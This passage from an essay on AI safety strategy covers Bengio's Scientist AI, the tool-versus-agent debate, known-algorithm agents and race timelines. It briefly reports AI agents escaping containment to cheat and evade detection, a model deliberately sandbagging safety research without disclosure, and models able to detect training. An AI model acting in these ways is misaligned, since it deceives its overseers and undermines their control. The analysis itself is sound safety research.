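The developers would therefore train the Predictor only on a fixed dataset. They couldn't reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, or use those results to choose between versions of it. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence-invariance. The developers could still include later events in the data for a new model.

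One of their examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly depending on what the Predictor announces. To steer the number to +10, the Predictor would have to push it up when it is below +10 and down when it is above. If the Predictor treats up and down symmetrically, it can't favour +10 over −10. But it could still steer the number to zero, because that target is the same in both directions. They acknowledge this gap and don't work out how much such symmetries protect against realistic harms.

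### Why more computing power might help

A fixed dataset and fixed starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each answer. The Predictor minimizes its training objective by giving exactly these probabilities, and more computing power should bring it closer to them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with existing AI systems, which experiments suggested became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

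However, compute can't make up for missing data. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor may predict that it is safe. Many individually harmless answers could also add up to something harmful, so the safety case has to assume that a perfect Predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable.

A real Predictor would be imperfect, and the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. Suppose developers could sort all possible Predictors by how badly they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then

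chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines. Most of the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Testers could prove that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a major harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such a harm. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

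This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R could be enormously larger. A single false belief, for example that flattery never harms lonely people, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had that belief, R would be at least about one in a million.

### All the knowledge, none of the goals

Scientist AI is nearly the opposite of the behaviorist AI because it would have knowledge of psychology, virology and AI research. It needs toxicology to recognize a dangerous answer about a toxin, and a model of people to predict what a user will do with that answer. Developers would weaken its safeguards if they filtered out such knowledge.

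The Scientist AI design still follows part of the minimality principle, because a Predictor that never searches for ways to change the world would avoid the kind of thinking Yudkowsky fears most. But the design doesn't limit what the AI can know.

The dangerous knowledge therefore stays inside the system, and the guardrail only controls who gets it. A thief who copied the Predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step in building a weapon, carrying out that step and reporting the result. They want security measures and laws to prevent this. AlphaFold, by contrast, would still only predict protein structures if someone ran it in a loop.

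### Could answers support a pivotal act?

The Predictor evaluates plans, but a person or another program has to come up with them. Suppose one plan in a billion would safely stop rival AI projects, and the Predictor wrongly approves one bad plan in a million. A person who asked about one plan every second would need about 32 years to get through a billion. A program could do it faster, but for every good plan it found, the Predictor would also have approved about 1,000 bad ones. The program would also be doing the broad search for plans that building only a Predictor was supposed to avoid.

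The Predictor's answers are much more useful when people can divide a project into smaller decisions. Suppose a team faces 30 independent decisions, as in the quantilizer example, and the answers raise its accuracy on each from 50% to 95%. Its chance of getting them all right rises from almost zero to about 21%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 74%. This approach could work for building a brain scanner, if the team knew which questions to ask. It would be harder for microscopic machines that have to work in the open air, because the team might not think of the most important question.

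People would then carry out the plan themselves or give it to an agent that the Predictor supervises. Bengio and colleagues prefer to put any necessary agency in software that people can read and audit, but they leave the safety of such agents to future work. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be its owner's most powerful resource, so the best plan it can suggest might be to let it act.

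The guardrail would also make Scientist AI refuse to help disable every AI chip in the world, since any sensible list of harms would presumably include that. Scientist AI's owners could make an exception for their own project, but then the guardrail would no longer protect anyone from that project's mistakes.

A more natural use would be to have Scientist AI supervise other companies' agents and block their dangerous actions. If every developer used it, this might reduce the danger without any single pivotal act, much as Critch's "pivotal process" would. But the least careful developers are the least likely to install it, so governments would probably have to require it. Bengio also intends Scientist AI for research on how to build superintelligence safely, which is close to the alignment breakthrough that Ngo suggested as a pivotal act.

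### Tool AI and AI services

The idea of a powerful AI that only gives advice is much older. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. One of his objections, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the organisation neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

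Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would calculate the same route and then drive it. The map software has no reason to trick anyone, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. He thought an AGI could work the same way, and that this "ought to be our default picture" of AGI.

Someone at the institute conceded that it hadn't answered this point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he renamed such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The new name emphasizes planning, which tools and agents both do and which Yudkowsky considers the dangerous part.

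Google Maps is also an unusually easy case, because a driver can see almost everything that matters about a route. A plan to build nanotechnology has far more consequences than anyone could read, so the software has to choose which ones to show. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the software's summary might leave out a serious drawback or present it in the most attractive way.

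Scientist AI partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's tool. That tool searches for the action that scores best and displays it, while the Predictor only estimates the probability that a statement is true. Nothing in that task favors plans that sound good. But if users ask about thousands of plans and choose the one with the highest probability of success, they add the search that the Predictor leaves out.

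Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* instead divides the work among separate AI services. One service might design a molecule, another look for faults in the design, and others develop new services. None would have to pursue a long-term goal of its own. Each service could be close to minimal even if the whole collection was extremely capable.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler's remark that the importance of concerns about dangerous agents is "assumed, not debated". It also argues that anyone who has good tool AIs could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent, a weakness that Scientist AI shares.

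### Why agents might win

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that people usually want a job done, and advice is only a substitute for that. Keeping a person involved also limits how fast the job gets done. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, infinitely fast software would only double the system's speed.

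People may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

The other reason is that agents should become more intelligent, because they can choose their own data and experiments and decide which parts of a problem deserve the most computation. Researchers get similar benefits when they end a medical trial early because the result is already clear. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so it should never do worse than a tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

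This argument is about ability and doesn't show that agents are any safer. A more capable agent might be more dangerous. But Gwern does raise a problem for anyone who wants to separate tools cleanly from agents, because even Google Maps affects the traffic it predicts when thousands of drivers follow its advice.

### What the spread of agents supports

The economic argument has held up well. By 2026, leading AI companies were selling agents that use computers and carry out long tasks, which is not the default Karnofsky expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to user demand and also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

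The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Fable 5.2 predicted protein structures much better when it could choose what to look up in databases, which fits Gwern's view. But the databases might have helped a well-designed tool just as much, and the tool AlphaFold 3 still did far better on unfamiliar structures. Language models also get most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, without needing to choose the text or act on it.

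Drexler was right that specialised services would remain useful. Claude found protein binders by running several of them. But Claude also did much of the coordinating that Drexler expected people to do, so a general agent ended up directing the services.

Incidents in 2026 support Bengio's concern about agents with goals nobody intended. In September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. These incidents are evidence against relying on agents, but they don't show that a goal-free predictor can be built or would be useful enough to replace them.

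### Objections to the design

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves seems to be just a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest.

A defender answered that agency depends mainly on training. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent. One trained only on whether its answers are correct probably wouldn't, because training never selected those answers for their effects. The critic accepted that agency is a matter of degree and that Bengio's methods push an AI in the right direction, but doubted that they would still work for a superhuman system. Another participant suggested that a less agent-like design might need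 more compute to reach the same ability, and that the extra compute could bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

A related worry is that several world models might fit the data equally well, which would let a superintelligence choose the one whose answers suited it. In the 2026 design, the Predictor is supposed to average over all such models, so it has no choice once the developers have set its starting assumptions. The guarantee depends on whether those assumptions are neutral, and it covers only one Predictor, so it doesn't rule out collusion between several.

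The Predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into ordinary language, and that training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. They accept that a hidden process in the Predictor's weights could encode beliefs that are never expressed in words, but argue that it would still have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm. This argument again depends on the theorem and on the unproven assumption that R is small.

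*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an AI can't learn what causes what without acting. If ice cream sales and drownings rise together, for instance, the figures alone don't show whether one causes the other. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The training data would also include the results of past experiments. That may be enough to learn much of existing science, but new science would require new experiments, and Scientist AI would have to wait for someone to carry them out.

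To answer the more general charge that such a system couldn't compete, Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding software to search databases, run simulations and use other tools. The software could use these only to improve its answer to the current question, and any part of it that learned which tools to use would have to learn from accuracy rather than from effects on the world. This would recover some of the advantages Gwern describes, but not the advantage an agent gets from learning from the results of its own actions, because the design forbids that kind of training.

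### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero released the formal safety case in July 2026. Later that month, it announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail for other companies' AI.

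By late November 2026, LawZero had not published a test of a working Scientist AI. The safety case specifies what converting raw text into facts and records of speech must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. It also leaves experiments on the design's main assumptions to future work. So there are no figures yet for how accurate the Predictor would be, how often the guardrail would miss a dangerous answer, or how much the design would reduce the AI's ability.

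In an experiment published by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They disturbed each model while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify that sentence. The models did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish random noise from dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network and that developers often use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained. If a Predictor had the same ability, its developers would have more reason to doubt that its honesty in training would last after release.

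## Whether a limited project could finish first

Developers who leave goals, knowledge or skills out of an AI usually take longer to finish, and a pivotal act is useful only if it happens before someone else builds an unlimited AGI. Yudkowsky's KANSI, a known-algorithm agent that doesn't redesign itself, is a good test case because its builders give up the AI's help in improving its own design, which may be what speeds up their rivals most.

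### Known algorithms on a very large cluster

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes how such a project might succeed. The project's developers take algorithms they understand, something like deep learning, and run them on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. People continuously watch the AI's processes and the problems it is trying to solve. In the hopeful version, the AI solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology without ever modifying itself. AlphaFold has since made great progress on protein folding with known algorithms, but nobody has used that progress to build nanotechnology.

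The design would make several safety problems much simpler. For example, the developers wouldn't have to show that the AI's goals and limits survive each time it rewrites itself.

The AI's operators can't get this benefit just by deciding that the AI won't improve itself. People can't edit their own brains, but they built calculators because they didn't like the way they did arithmetic. An AI that wanted to think differently might build something outside itself to do the thinking. Its operators would have to watch for this constantly and might miss some cases.

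In the discussion under the article, Yudkowsky gives the conditions for a KANSI to come first. AGI has to become possible at a stage when refusing to let AI redesign AI isn't a huge disadvantage. The careful organisation also needs a lot of resources, and perhaps a modest lead in algorithms, while its competitor has to be medium-sized and have fewer resources. The careful organisation can then use more computing power to make up for not having AI redesign its AI. He doesn't count ordinary training as self-improvement, because training doesn't change an algorithm so much that people stop understanding it.

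The condition about size looks doubtful in 2026. The best-funded AI companies also use AI heavily in their research, so a careful project would probably face a rival at least as well funded.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano saw no meaningful distinction between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that help people design AI. Researchers already relied on powerful software tools, and he expected these tools to improve, probably fairly smoothly, until people had nothing useful to add.

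Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now describes a similar range. In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he puts everyday uses at one end, such as having a model write code that filters data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human understanding. A limited project has to draw a line somewhere between the two. Refusing all help from AI would rule out even a coding assistant.

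Christiano also thought the KANSI was just one more inefficient design whose supporters would have to persuade everyone not to use a better one. He called this approach "clearly doomed" unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on a claim he thought extremely probable, that AI systems able to design other AIs would be no help with alignment. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program that improved itself to some extent, while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. If so, a project that accepted AI's help would get more capable systems without learning how to align them.

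Christiano agreed that AI might help less with alignment than with capabilities, because researchers can test by experiment whether a new system is more capable but may have to ask a person whether it is aligned. Still, he didn't see why AI would be no help at all. He also argued that if developers had aligned one year's AI, using it to help design the next year's wouldn't make the new one much harder to align. He conceded that keeping the same design for longer could make control easier.

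GPT-6 Astra did poorer work on safety research without disclosing it. This gives Yudkowsky's worry some support, although the poorer work seems to have been deliberate rather than due to a lack of ability. Even if Yudkowsky is right about alignment, a KANSI has to be finished in time.

### Twelve months against fifteen

Suppose that without help from AI, the limited project would need 12 more months and its rival would need 15. If the rival uses AI to work 1.9 times as fast, it finishes in 15 / 1.9 = 7.9 months, about four months ahead of the limited project.

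But the limited project has a smaller system to build. If it needs to do only a fraction f of its remaining work, it finishes first when

12f < 15 / 1.9, so f < 0.66

The smaller target has to save the limited project at least a third of the work. More generally, let f be the fraction of the full work that the smaller target requires. If the full work would take the limited project L months, the rival has R months left without AI help, and AI makes the rival s times as fast, the limited project finishes first when f < R / (L × s).

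The table gives the largest share of its 12 months' work that the limited project could need and still win.

| Lead before AI help | Rival 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| 3 months | 96% | 78% | 66% | 42% |
| 6 months | All of it | 94% | 79% | 50% |
| 12 months | All of it | All of it | All of it | 67% |

The limited project would need a lead of almost 11 months to beat a rival that works 1.9 times as fast, if it saved no work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A limited project in the United States might therefore have enough of a lead over a Chinese rival, but probably not over another American one.

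The calculation so far also leaves out the time needed to carry out the pivotal act. The limited project has to build its AI and then complete the act, whereas a careless rival could cause a catastrophe as soon as its AGI works. If the act takes two months, the limit on f falls from 66% to 49%.

Nobody knows f for a real project. It could be small if the pivotal act needs only chemistry and engineering. AlphaFold, for example, took far less computing power to train than a general model. But if the AI needs general reasoning, the limited project has to do much of the same work as its rival. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2 in two skills and still had to train a leading general model, which suggests that some limits save very little work. The extra safety work that Bensinger wants would also raise f.

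If the limited project relaxed its rule and allowed enough help from AI to work 1.3 times as fast, it could win with up to 86% of the work still to do. Its developers would then have to decide which kinds of help leave them with a system they understand. Code that filters data seems fairly harmless, since a person can read it, but a new training algorithm that only another AI understands would defeat the purpose of a KANSI.

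### How METR measured the speed-up

The 1.9 figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

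The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to a Korean summary of the assessment, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025. METR defines acceleration as the ratio of the two rates, so Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

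Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The result is uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration, and other ways of analysing the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. The index covers only tasks with answers that are easy to check, and a pivotal act would include a lot of work whose results are harder to check.

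A more important difficulty for the race is that the figure of 1.9 measures Anthropic's progress against its own past, while the limited project gives up only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. METR therefore also considers how fast Anthropic would have progressed in October 2026 without AI, which nobody can observe. In an invented example, a quantity that used to double every year now grows ninefold each year, but would have tripled without AI. Because the growth is exponential, METR compares logarithms. The total acceleration is log 9 / log 2, or about 3.2, while the acceleration from AI is log 9 / log 3 = 2.

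METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration is due to AI. If that means 80% of the 14 extra points a year, Anthropic would have gained 17.8 points a year without AI, so AI makes its progress 29 / 17.8 = 1.6 times as fast. With a three-month lead, the limited project could then win with up to 78% of its work still to do, rather than 66%.

The 80% is the weakest number in this calculation. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible aim in a race, but it means outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

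### A one-time gain, or an increasing one

Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic might have made the same gain later.

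This would improve a KANSI project's chances of finishing first. Reasoning training is a known method, so a limited project could use it too, and would lose less by refusing help from AI.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combines the two explanations. Anthropic's scores fit a jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but this version also includes a lasting increase, close to the 1.6 calculated above.

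The speed-up could also keep growing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that it could compound very quickly, as better models make researchers faster and the researchers build better models. If the rival starts at 1.9 times its unaided speed and this figure doubles every six months, it finishes its 15 months of work in 5.6 months, and the limited project has less than 47% of the time its own work needs. The doubling time is invented, but the calculation shows why a project that refuses AI's help shouldn't assume its rival's speed will stay the same.

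Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, also argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Some of a model's progress comes from using more computing power to train it, which AI doesn't speed up. To double the total, researchers would have to find better methods perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

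√(labour × computing power)

so the labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff put it as high as 12.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what Yudkowsky's condition about resources would require. A limited project with ordinary human researchers would need 4 to 9 times as much computing power for experiments as its rival to find new methods equally fast. If the rival is already one of the richest AI companies, probably nobody has that much. A KANSI might avoid the problem by needing few new methods, but only if the known ones are already good enough for a pivotal act.

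### When one company slows down

Anthropic has begun to slow itself down a little. In November 2026, it postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

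These measures don't make Anthropic's AI minimal. The 14-day wait restricts what researchers may do with a model, but the model keeps all its abilities. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause costs the company sales, but it doesn't slow research if staff can still use the models.

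Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay such measures cause. The last column below adds each delay to the 7.9 months the rival needs, as if the rival had adopted the measure.

| Measure | Median delay | Share of its work the limited project could need |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 66% |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | 70% |
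| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | 82% |

The percentages are only rough, because the estimates for the waits concern when AI can fully automate AI research, while the estimate for the pretraining delay concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive. The waits would delay the automation of nearly all office work by more than they delay the automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for the 14-day wait and 3.5 to 5 months for the longer one.

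A six-week delay is forecast to gain only two or three days, probably because research continues during those weeks and the postponed model is trained with better methods. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low. A wait before using new models for research affects every generation of models, and each small delay leaves the company with weaker tools for building the next one.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. This is fair if he means the risk of falling behind other companies, but the estimates suggest that six weeks barely postpones the danger.

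Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the pause sets Anthropic back. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks training them further anyway. Another replies that if the pause were fake, somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

A third commenter explains why a company that fears AI might still keep racing. Suppose it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake.

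The same figures can test whether a limited design is worth the risk of losing. Suppose the limits raise the chance of a good outcome to 95% if the company still finishes first, and that without limits it would certainly finish first. If it finishes first with probability p, the limits are worthwhile when

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

so p must be above 57%. A company with a tiny lead could therefore believe that minimal AI is much safer and still have a reason not to build it.

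### Limits that help a company compete

Limits could also help a company in the race, for example by attracting staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

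By his own account, restraint has still meant that Anthropic at times gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead. The approach also works best for the leading company, so a company that follows it has a reason to stay in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. This is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are far too low, as he believes.

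Limiting a system might also get it to market sooner. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model, and the government could block the release. A system too narrow to count as a frontier model could presumably avoid most of these hurdles. It would also be cheaper to train and run.

A company that sells protein design could gain from all of these. Its customers don't want an AI that can persuade people or do AI research, and a hospital might trust the company more if its AI lacked those abilities.

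A project that plans a pivotal act is in a worse position. It has no customers, and the secrecy MIRI wanted would prevent it from using its AI's limits to gain outsiders' trust. It could still use the limits to recruit people who worry about AI, but it would have to tell them what the AI was for.

### Rules for everyone

A law could slow a limited project's rivals even if they did not want to be careful. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could then extend the wait.

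This kind of rule would suit a KANSI very well. The limited project doesn't use new models to improve AI, so the wait wouldn't slow it down, while the rival would lose about two months. This happens to equal the time the pivotal act took in the earlier example, so with both included, the limited project can again need up to about 66% of the rival's work and still finish first.

A cap on the size of training runs would have nearly the opposite effect, because a KANSI makes up for its simple methods by running them on a very large cluster. A low enough cap would stop the limited project before it stopped a rival with more efficient algorithms.

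Caps also get weaker as algorithms improve. At the pace of improvement seen in image recognition, a developer just under a fixed cap could do after three years what once took about 16 times as much computing power. A government would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms. Lifland would cap the computing power companies use for AI research, and prefers this to blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

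MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while people kept access to current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

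Enforcement is difficult because the two countries don't trust each other, so the draft relies on several kinds of verification as well as legal bans. It also prohibits research that would make violations harder to detect. This might include work on training large models across thousands of scattered home computers, which are much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

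Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to reach an agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while they negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would want the United States to continue as slowly as it could without losing.

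### If the rules work

A treaty strong enough to protect a limited project from every rival would already achieve most of the pivotal act's purpose. As long as the treaty held, nobody could build an unaligned AGI, so the acute risk period would be over or at least suspended.

The treaty would probably forbid the limited project too, because a minimal AGI is still an AGI and research towards one would bring superintelligence closer. Aguirre's rules might allow such an AI as a tool if people approved each of its steps. But it is hard to imagine China or the United States signing an agreement that let a company from the other country build an AI to disable the world's chips.

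A limited project might be useful if the treaty were likely to fail eventually, for example because better algorithms let people train dangerous models in secret. The coalition could then build a minimal AI, perhaps to design a brain scanner or better ways to monitor computers. It would have years instead of months, so it wouldn't have to worry about f. Several governments would also share control of the result, which would make it closer to Critch's pivotal process than to an act by one laboratory.

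Weaker rules make a pivotal act more necessary but give the limited project less protection. A 60- to 90-day wait would slow its rivals without stopping them, so somebody would still have to end the danger. The project would then have perhaps ten months, and it could succeed only if it already had a lead or had found an act that needed much less AI than its rivals were building. Christiano thought people would accept an inefficient design only if the whole world took the danger extremely seriously. Such a world could probably agree to stop AGI development without building an AGI first.
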